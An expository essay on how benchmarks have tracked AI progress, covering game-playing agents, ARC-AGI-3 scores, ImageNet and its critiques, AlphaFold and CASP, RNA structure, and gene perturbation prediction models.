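The two teams disagreed about whose result counted. Badia and colleagues placed the first version of Go-Explore (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *Go-Explore*, 2019) among methods that "side-step the exploration problem" with outside knowledge or special access. Ecoffet and colleagues replied in 2020 that Badia's team had tested Agent57 mostly without random disturbances. Both complaints are fair, but the first seems more serious for real tasks, since nobody can restore a kitchen to the state it was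 in a minute ago.

But robots often train in simulation, where the same trick works. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm the task of putting an object on a particular shelf, and rewarded it only for success. A standard reinforcement learning method earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and the resulting strategies succeeded in 99% of trials.

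### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In 2019 two programs reached professional level at much more complicated games. They dealt with late feedback in different ways.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program made roughly 20,000 choices per game. If it had been rewarded only for the result, it would have had to work out which of those choices mattered. OpenAI's staff instead rewarded it for things such as gold, experience, survival and destroyed towers, and subtracted the other team's rewards so that the two teams couldn't both gain. The program learned by self-play without any human games, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go, and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months.

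An earlier OpenAI experiment gives some idea of how much the shaping helped. In a one-against-one version of the game, a program rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than one with shaped rewards. It still reached semi-professional level, though the best shaped version became stronger. So late feedback didn't make learning impossible there, presumably because every game still ended with a winner.

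OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. These games used only 17 of the more than 100 heroes.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build an army and fight for control of a map they can only partly see. It first learned to imitate human players by training on 971,000 recorded games. That alone made it better than about 84% of active players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The main reward was based on the result of the game, with smaller rewards for following strategies taken from human games.

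An early version of AlphaStar won ten of its eleven games against two professionals in 2018 and 2019. The final version was rated above 99.8% of active players with each of the game's three races. In DeepMind's comparisons, programs trained without human data were far weaker. StarCraft strategies take many coordinated steps to work, so a program that starts from random play is unlikely to discover them. Training on human games made AlphaStar good enough to learn from its wins and losses.

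OpenAI Five relied on people's knowledge of what progress looks like, while AlphaStar relied on records of human play. The games and the restrictions differed too much to tell which method is better. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute many successes of this period to carefully designed, informative rewards, which are hard to write for most practical problems.

### Language models and unfamiliar games

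Each of these programs practised one game for a very long time. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests what a system can do the first time it plays a game, without instructions or points. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on one of 4,096 cells, and the only sign of success is that a level ends.

*ARC-AGI-3* uses games chosen so that random play should finish a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The designers allowed easier opening levels, and in one game random play finishes the first level once in 355 attempts. A game qualified only if at least two of ten ordinary people completed it on first sight, so the claim that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that everyone can.

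If a typical good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a actions, the model's score for that level is (h/a)², up to a limit slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that matches the human's action count on the first level and finishes no others scores about 7%. The best model in March 2026 scored 0.5%, which means it was failing most of the introductory levels.

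The winner of a 2025 trial contest worked much like the Atari programs. It was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture, and it scored 12.58% on a preview set. The language models that later overtook it rely far less on blind trial and error. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. The model translated some games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

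In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues made this approach explicit with software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. This helps explain how a model can manage without points. If it predicts the next picture before each move, it can check its understanding of the rules after every move instead of waiting for the level to end. Their 99% score is for the public games, which are easier and which ARC Prize excludes from its rankings.

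Scores on the private games rose very quickly in the autumn. The middle column of the table below shows scores under the standard set-up, where models keep only their own notes between moves. GPT-6 Astra's score in that column comes from ARC Prize's September report, and Faisal gave the other three in December. The last column comes from ARC Prize's results list, which appears to show each model's best result with any approved set-up.

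| Model | Standard set-up | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about the differences between the columns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official test understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. According to The Decoder, the software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and ARC Prize answered that a common set-up without special settings keeps the comparison fair. The second column is probably more informative about how models handle late feedback, because a player that forgets why it made its last move has to rediscover what it learned, much like an Atari program that loses its way back to a promising room. The first column still matters for comparing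 companies, and the top two models are in a different order there.

ARC Prize found that, on the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, where it thinks for longer. Maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 compared with about $48,000, because the model finished games in fewer moves.

It is harder to tell how much of the rise reflects a general ability to learn new games. A company could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them, and *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which use static puzzles. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 used the number code for colours from those puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. The private games differ from the public ones by design, which makes this kind of preparation less useful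 but doesn't rule it out.

A large model is no longer essential. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a compressed open model on one graphics card, without internet access. The entry kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses instead of training on the test games.

A model can do well on the still puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where it infers a rule from examples, and still do badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling scores 2.6%. Different set-ups may explain some of that gap, but it is larger than any gap between set-ups in the table above.

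## Image classification: what concentrated study of one benchmark produced

An Atari game generates a score automatically, but people have to label photographs before a program's answers can be scored. The ImageNet project did this on a scale that nobody in computer vision had attempted. By 2014 it had collected 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories, and paid online workers had checked that each photograph belonged in its category.

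A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 turned 1,000 of these categories into a benchmark. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) sets out the rules. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran them on 100,000 new ones, whose labels the organisers kept secret. Each photograph had one official label, such as "red fox" or "water bottle". A system could make five guesses per photograph, because many photographs show several objects and the label names only one. The top-5 error rate is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

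Image classification needs no simulator. The labels record human judgements, so a network can learn by imitating them, and researchers can easily check its answers against them. The network gets feedback after every photograph. But the labels also limit what the benchmark can measure, because a system that correctly identifies something the labellers missed can lose points for it.

### How the error rate fell

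In 2011 the winning system still relied on hand-designed image features. A year later AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The task had changed little, so the improvement came from the method and from the graphics cards that made it practical. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and most of them used convolutional networks.

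*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the first error rate below the usual estimate of human error, 5.1%. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired this part of the contest once the error fell below 2.5%.

| Date | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Contest winner, with hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
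| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | He and colleagues' networks | 4.94% |
| Late 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The human error estimate of 5.1% comes from one person. Russakovsky's team tested two people, who chose their five guesses for each photograph from a list of all 1,000 categories with example pictures. The person who got 5.1% wrong practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute. The other practised on only 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the second person's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list, which has little to do with visual ability.

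The 5.1% human error rate was measured on 1,500 photographs, so chance alone could move it by about a point in either direction. Kaiming He and colleagues beat it by 0.16 points, which is not a meaningful difference, though ResNet's lead later that year was clearer. They also cautioned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. Much of the benchmark tests knowledge that few people have, such as how to tell similar dog breeds apart.

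### Three reasons for doubt

A low error rate could overstate how well these systems recognise objects, for three reasons. Researchers had tuned their networks against the same test photographs for years, so some design choices may have worked only on those photographs. The networks may have learned the labellers' habits as well as what objects look like. The photographs, most of which people had shared online, may also be easier to classify than those taken in ordinary use. The evidence is weakest for tuning, fairly good for labels among the later systems, and strongest for the choice of photographs.

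### Tuning to one test set

The contest's test labels were secret, but most papers reported results on a separate set of 50,000 photographs with public labels. A team could try many versions of a network on this set and publish the best one.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set to find out how much this mattered. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying workers to check them. They tested more than sixty models on 10,000 new photographs. For most models, accuracy on the first guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%.

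Such a drop has three possible parts:

drop = effect of tuning + difference between the two sets of photographs + chance

Chance accounts for only about one point with 10,000 photographs. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models came after more years of tuning, so if tuning were the cause, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

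new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old photographs was therefore worth slightly more than a point on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores could fall while the ranking survives. Suppose each network has a skill s, and the difficulty of the photographs follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If a network's chance of success depends on its skill minus the difficulty, its accuracy works out as

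Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Raising the average difficulty μ moves every network down the curve by the same distance. The actual results come close to this: the best model moved down by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.32. Slightly harder photographs would therefore explain most of the pattern without any effect of tuning.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that each photograph showed the labelled object, and built three test sets from the same pool. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on the set with 73% average agreement and by 3 on the set with 85%, but rose by 2 on the set with 93%. All three sets had correct labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports that another team traced the large drop to a statistical bias that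 the replication had introduced by accident. Only about ten workers judged a typical photograph, so some hard ones looked easier than they were.

These results can't rule out that tuning to the old test set inflated every model's score equally, but they do rule out the more worrying possibility that the later gains existed only on that test set. The gains may have carried over partly because researchers mostly acted on clear improvements, and so learned little from each test. The networks they tried were also rather alike, which may have left less room to pick one that was merely lucky.

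### Learning the quirks of the labels

Beyer and colleagues relabeled the 50,000 public test photographs. Six models suggested labels for each one. The team kept the original label when all six models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 photographs, five people judged each suggestion. A photograph could now have several correct labels, and the team discarded 3,163 photographs that had none.

A one-point gain on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half. Part of that difference may arise because models near the top have less room to improve. But the original labels themselves scored only 90.0% when checked against the new ones, and the two best individual models scored 90.5%. At that level, agreeing more often with the original labels is no longer good evidence of better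 vision.

The models had evidently learned which object ImageNet tends to name when a photograph shows several. Most photographs with the label "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A system that named one of the correct objects at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. The two strongest models that Beyer's team examined in detail both matched it 71% of the time, and even VGG-16, a network from 2014, did so 60% of the time.

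That skill is arguably less useful when the official label isn't what the photograph is mainly about. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the label usually comes from the search query that found the photograph, and often doesn't match the most prominent object. Their seven trained annotators relabelled the whole set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category.

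Their results also allow a comparison between EVA-02, a specialist image classifier, and GPT-5.4, a general model, on photographs that show only one category of object. When the new annotators agreed with the original label, EVA-02 was right 97% of the time and GPT-5.4 81%. When they rejected it, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. We would expect this if EVA-02 had partly learned the original labellers' mistakes. However, the new annotators could see suggestions from language models while they worked, which may have favoured GPT-5.4.

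Label quirks explain only part of the progress. Beyer's team asked people to review the models' remaining errors and found that stronger models made steadily fewer clear mistakes.

### Photographs unlike ordinary ones

People choose which photographs to share, so a chair in ImageNet usually stands upright in a suitable room. To remove much of that choice, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph objects at home for *ObjectNet*. Instructions on their phones specified one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. The resulting test set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

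On those shared categories, six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 was right on its first guess 29% of the time, while seven people scored around 95% in a preliminary test. Newer models did better on both sets, but the gap between the sets didn't close.

Because the instructions were random, the team could identify what lowered accuracy. Accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations, and 15 between camera angles. When the team used only the most favourable conditions, accuracy returned most of the way to ImageNet levels. Extra training helped less than usual. ResNet-152 reached only 50% accuracy after further training on 64 ObjectNet photographs of each shared category.

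Ali Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that the test had mixed up two tasks by giving the models whole scenes, often with several objects, instead of only the object to be named. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that isolating the object recovers a substantial part of the loss. So the 40 to 45 points overstate how badly the models recognise an unusually placed object. But the objection also confirms that the models depended heavily on the background, which matters in practice because a robot tidying a kitchen would not receive cropped pictures.

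The new test sets also have wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 photographs are mislabelled in Recht's set, or about 4%, which could account for a noticeable part of the 11-to-14-point drop. They estimate the same minimum number for ObjectNet's shared categories, but that is about 2% of the photographs, far too little to explain a drop of more than 40 points.

### Where researchers put their effort

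Few benchmarks have been studied this closely. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The most popular 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95% combined.

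Ott and colleagues took the 654 benchmarks that had enough results and sorted their record-score curves by shape. Of 1,079 curves, 460 rose fairly steadily, as ImageNet's did. Another 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat before a sudden jump. A curve may be flat because scores are saturated (too close to the maximum to separate systems), because methods stalled, or because researchers lost interest. The 654 benchmarks are only about a sixth of the collection, so the survey mostly describes progress on benchmarks that people kept working on.

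Ott and colleagues also summarise a 2021 study in which Koch and colleagues found that a few prominent organisations had created a large share of the widely used datasets, and that this concentration had grown over time. Researchers were also increasingly using some datasets for tasks other than the original one. Language research was an exception, with more new datasets made for particular tasks.

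Concentrating on one benchmark is useful because researchers can compare methods only if they test them on the same thing. But *The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 paper by Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, showed that the ranking of methods on popular collections of benchmarks can change considerably depending on which tasks are included. A method may therefore do well partly because it suits the tasks that the field already uses. This is compatible with Recht's finding, since his team changed the photographs and kept the task.

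### What the name of a benchmark promises

Even a perfectly labelled ImageNet would measure only how well a system names objects from a fixed list. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no fixed dataset has enough construct validity to measure a general ability such as visual understanding.

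Raji and colleagues think a sound test of general vision would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of what vision involves. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database built for another purpose. Of its photographs with a known location, 45% were from the United States and only about 1% each were from China and India. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined practical tasks. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as studying a system's errors or removing its parts one at a time to see what each contributes.

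They also object to what people inferred from the scores. Baidu cheated on the benchmark, which helped it make stronger claims for its products. An earlier version of the paper notes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, cited ImageNet in 2018 when arguing that artificial general intelligence might be possible soon. That forecast looks much better now than it did in 2021, but this doesn't show that progress in naming objects was strong evidence for it.

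The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument in a 2024 essay whose title, *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, quotes a headline in *Nature*. The headline was based on benchmarks with names such as "image classification" and "reading comprehension". Mitchell replied that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. A system may have seen the test questions during training (contamination, a larger worry for programming tests), or very similar ones. It may also use shortcuts. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied partly on rulers, which were more common in photographs of malignant tumours. And a test score that predicts a person's real-world performance may not predict a machine's.

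Much of what researchers learned from ImageNet worked elsewhere, which is a good defence against some of this criticism. Recht and colleagues describe experiments in which Kornblith and colleagues retrained ImageNet models on other image datasets. The models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on those datasets too. Beyer and colleagues say that network designs and training methods from ImageNet also helped with other tasks, including language, speech and Go. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, used the same design as ResNet, which lets information skip past layers and so makes very deep networks easier to train. Raji and colleagues themselves cite the view that the deep learning movement would have been impossible without ImageNet.

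This defence is convincing for the methods, but less so for the trained systems. Kornblith's models had to be retrained on each new dataset before the test, and the ObjectNet results show that models can do worse without that step. As with Go, the methods carried over much better than the trained systems did.

### Image understanding in 2026

ImageNet scores can now also make a system look too weak. On the original labels, GPT-5.4 got 72.5% right on its first guess in Volkov's tests, about the same as VGG-16's 71.6% in Beyer's. Yet GPT-5.4 can answer questions about a photograph, which VGG-16 can't do. GPT-5.4's score is low partly because it has to guess which of several visible objects the label names, and because some categories differ only slightly. Correcting the labels raised its score by 5 points and EVA-02's by less than 0.1.

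"Wall clock" is an ImageNet category, so a system can get full marks for naming the clock even if it can't tell the time. In September 2025, ClockBench tested people and eleven leading models on reading analogue clocks. People read 89% of them correctly and the best model read 13%, although image classifiers had passed estimated human accuracy on ImageNet ten years earlier.

That result is several model generations old. The best models now correctly answer nearly all the short questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, some of which are about pictures, though most of their mistakes there are still errors of perception.

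## Protein structure: decades of public data and a blind test

People can label a photograph in seconds, but measuring the shape of a single protein can take months or years. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and the protein's function depends on that shape. Biologists can cheaply read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, from DNA. By 2021 they knew billions of sequences but had measured the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins. Researchers had tried for half a century to predict shapes from sequences instead of measuring them.

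### A contest without an answer key

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but biologists who used their methods did not see it. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some groups may have "predicted" structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest meant to prevent this. Every two years, the organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still measuring or have just measured but not released. Entrants typically have three weeks to send in predictions. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing which team made which prediction.

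This guards against tuning to the test, which had worried researchers who used ImageNet. Teams don't have the answers, and each contest uses new proteins, so whatever they learn from earlier contests has to work on proteins they haven't seen. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, most of the targets are also harder to predict than a typical newly measured structure.

Since 1998 the contest has used a score called GDT-TS. A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and checks how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its correct position. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 Å of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

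GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 40% of the atoms within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all within 8 Å scores 70. A score around 20 means the prediction is mostly random, around 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. Because even a partly correct shape raises the score, researchers could detect small improvements long before anyone had a useful method.

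Entrants in the blind test got better at finding proteins related to the target whose structures had already been measured, and at copying their shapes, but overall progress nearly stopped from 2002 to 2016.

### What AlphaFold 2 could draw on

DeepMind's 2020 entry, AlphaFold 2, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB* (2026) says the archive held more than 150,000 experimental structures when developers trained AlphaFold and similar programs. Lupas and colleagues attribute the data behind the breakthrough to decades of scientists' work and "many billions of dollars in public investment".

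Its other main source was the sequences of related proteins, which contain hints about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one larger may make the protein work badly until a second mutation makes the other smaller. Across thousands of species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if far apart in the chain. Early attempts to use this failed because positions can also change together without touching. From about 2010, statistical methods that considered all pairs at once distinguished the two cases much better, and in 2017 neural networks improved on those methods.

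*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system combines these sources. Given a new sequence, AlphaFold searches databases for relatives and lines them up in a table, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. One of these databases covers 2.2 billion sequences. If the Protein Data Bank contains measured structures of close relatives, AlphaFold also retrieves a few of those.

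The network then builds a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions, to hold what it has inferred about how the two are placed relative to each other. It passes information between the tables through 48 blocks of layers. Columns that change together alter the entry for that pair, and the pair entries affect which parts of the alignment the network uses next. The design also takes account of geometry. For any three positions i, j and k, the distances d must satisfy

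d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k)

because a detour through j can't be shorter than the direct line. The network therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to.

Another part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one separately. The chain can break during these moves, which lets the network correct one region without moving the rest. The result then goes back through the whole network several times for refinement.

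During training, the program compared each predicted structure with the measured one. It lined the two up at each amino acid in turn and measured how far all the atoms were from their correct positions. So the network got feedback on every part of its answer, whereas AlphaGo's self-play network got one result per game. The network also had to fill in entries that the team had hidden in the table of related sequences, much as a language model predicts missing words.

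To get more training data, the team then used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, most of which had no measured structure, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence. They trained a new network on a mixture of 75% predicted and 25% measured structures. It was considerably more accurate than a network trained on measured structures alone.

### The 2020 result

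| Contest | Results on proteins without a known relative to copy (GDT-TS) |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Essentially random |
| Before 2018 | About 40 for the best predictions |
| 2018 | Over 60 for the best predictions |
| 2020 | Usually above 80 for AlphaFold 2, and below 60 for the best of the other entries |

Across all targets, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8 Å. DeepMind's first AlphaFold had won in 2018 but gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

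The result was so good that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas's group, which was also assessing the entries, had tried for almost ten years to work out a protein's structure from measurements and failed. A sufficiently accurate prediction would supply the missing information, and the answer couldn't have been leaked because nobody had solved the structure. The group solved it easily using AlphaFold 2's predictions, while the other teams' predictions had too many local errors to help much.

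CASP used only 87 protein parts for the main comparison, so Jumper and colleagues also tested 3,144 newer proteins without close relatives in the training data. The median error was 1.46 Å. This test was not blind, but it measured error across whole chains, where one misplaced section can produce a large error.

### No simulator of folding

Researchers had long tried to simulate the forces that fold a protein. This takes an enormous amount of computation even for medium-sized proteins, and the available models of these forces aren't accurate enough. AlphaFold 2 skips the folding process and predicts only the final shape. It uses a physical model of forces at the end to correct impossible bonds, but Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not make the predictions more accurate.

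The system also doesn't need any information about what a protein does or about the cell or animal it comes from. Its designers built in a good deal of knowledge about geometry and evolution, but that is a small part of biology.

Of the five features in the first section, protein structure prediction lacked a simulator and human performance data, and it didn't need a broad world model. Its training examples were measurements of nature rather than people's attempts at the task. That probably helped, because a system that learns from measurements isn't limited to human skill. Checking a new prediction in a laboratory is slow and expensive, but training could use structures that laboratories had already measured.

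### Single proteins and complexes since 2020

Structure predictions for single proteins now have little room to improve. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) that accuracy hardly changed between the 2022 and 2024 contests. They think predictions for most proteins already match the measurements as closely as experimental error allows. AlphaFold 3, which also handles other kinds of molecules, improved accuracy only modestly.

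The structures of groups of proteins that bind together are harder to predict, although deep learning greatly improved those predictions in 2022. Antibodies are still especially hard, probably because related sequences don't show which part of an antibody touches the molecule it binds. In 2024 a group that combined AlphaFold with physical modelling had some success, but its scores were still poor on three of eight antibody complexes. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories at the November 2026 contest, including antibody complexes. The team's software runs several prediction programs and picks the best result. These rankings don't show how much accuracy has improved since 2024.

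### RNA

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, is also a chain that folds into a shape. RNA predictions are judged in the same contest as protein predictions, with much the same scores, but far fewer RNA structures have been measured. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 predictions for 35 RNA molecules and one DNA molecule. For each of the 19 molecules with a similar structure already on record, at least one team got the overall shape roughly right. Teams did so for only 2 of the other 17. The best groups all relied on human experts, and the best deep learning systems were no better than older methods.

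More effort did little to improve predictions of RNA structure. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* reports that the number of research groups in the RNA contest rose from 25 in 2022 to 46 in 2024, but Kretsch and colleagues found no notable gain in accuracy after accounting for how many targets had a similar known structure.

One of the two successes was OLE RNA, a long molecule with no similar structure to copy. It had an unusually large set of related sequences, equivalent to about 235 distinct ones, and an extensive scientific literature on its function. AlphaFold 3 ranked 8th on molecules with many related sequences but 19th on those with few.

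### Proteins that change shape

Many proteins move between several shapes, but a structure in the Protein Data Bank usually shows one. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 to produce the structure most likely to appear there. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three proteins from the 2020 contest that laboratories had studied in solution. For two of them, AlphaFold 2's prediction fitted the raw measurements at least as well as the laboratory's own structure. For the third, which moves a lot, it fitted less well.

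Kryshtafovych and colleagues likewise found that predictions of alternative shapes in 2024 were usually poor unless a similar structure was available, though there were few test cases. The right answer is also harder to define when a protein has more than one shape, because a score that compares a prediction with one measured shape would penalise a system for correctly predicting another.

### Switching genes on or off

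Biologists can raise or lower the activity of one gene and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. Predicting these changes would let them skip many experiments. Several companies and universities have trained large neural networks for this, some on data from millions of cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep learning models with very simple methods in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, published in *Nature Methods* in 2025. In the main experiment, researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other 62 pairs. The simple method just adds the two separate effects:

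predicted activity = activity with A raised + activity with B raised − normal activity

All activities are on a logarithmic scale. This formula uses no data on pairs, yet every deep learning model had a substantially larger error.

The models were also no better at identifying gene pairs with a surprising combined effect than a method that always predicts no change from normal. For most genes, three of the models gave nearly the same prediction whichever genes the experiment had altered.

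In a second test, the models predicted the effects of altering genes that had not been altered in the training experiments. None consistently beat the average of the training results or a simple linear model. The most accurate method was a linear model pretrained on gene-altering experiments in a different type of cell. Pretraining on large amounts of data from unaltered cells helped very little, so the kind of data seems to have mattered more than the amount.

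Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other groups have found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia at the drug company Pfizer also beat the leading models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025). *Systema* (2025) reports that averages did about as well as three leading models across ten datasets. Earlier claims of success depended partly on weaker comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023), for example, tested its model on single genes against another neural network, a method that predicts no change and a method based on a map of gene interactions, but not against the average of the training results.

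Work from 2026 makes the earlier findings less clear but doesn't reverse them. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) notes that several newer benchmarks use measures on which the pretrained models do better, and considers the question open. On the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) again finds that a simple method is at least as good as deep models on four datasets. In single-cell research, the winning method can depend on the measure, whereas protein researchers could settle such arguments with a blind contest and an agreed score.

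### Scarce data or a harder problem?

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of measured structures is more likely to be the main cause of the weaker predictions for RNA, although its parts also interact differently from those of proteins, which may make the problem harder in itself. The success with OLE RNA fits this view, although it is only one molecule. So does the sharp drop in AlphaFold 2's accuracy for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

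A test of general-purpose AI gives cleaner evidence that access to data matters, because the proteins were the same with and without it. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested twelve coding agents on predicting structures from the 2024 contest without specialised neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 when it could search sequence and structure databases and 24.1, close to random, when it could not. Physical models of the forces were of little use as a substitute for the databases. Using them to choose the better of two attempts by the same agent was barely better than guessing.

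But proteins may also be easier to learn from. In *Domain classification of archaeal proteomes reveals conserved fold repertoire*, Grishin and colleagues (2026) examined 124,075 proteins from archaea, single-celled organisms that account for under 1% of measured structures. Fewer than 0.1% of the proteins were well folded but did not resemble any known shape. Evolution evidently reuses shapes across distant forms of life, so a structure from one species is informative about many others. The study relied on AlphaFold's predictions, which may miss some new shapes, but the pattern is strong. If RNA shapes recur less often, RNA researchers would need more structures than protein researchers did to reach the same accuracy.

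Data on gene activity are clearly scarce. The two main datasets in the GEARS paper cover 1,543 and 1,092 altered genes. Each includes more than 170,000 cells, but cells with the same alteration largely repeat one another, much like successive positions from one game of Go. There may also be little for a complex model to find. In the experiment with pairs of genes, only about 4% of the measured effects differed clearly from the sum of the two genes' separate effects.

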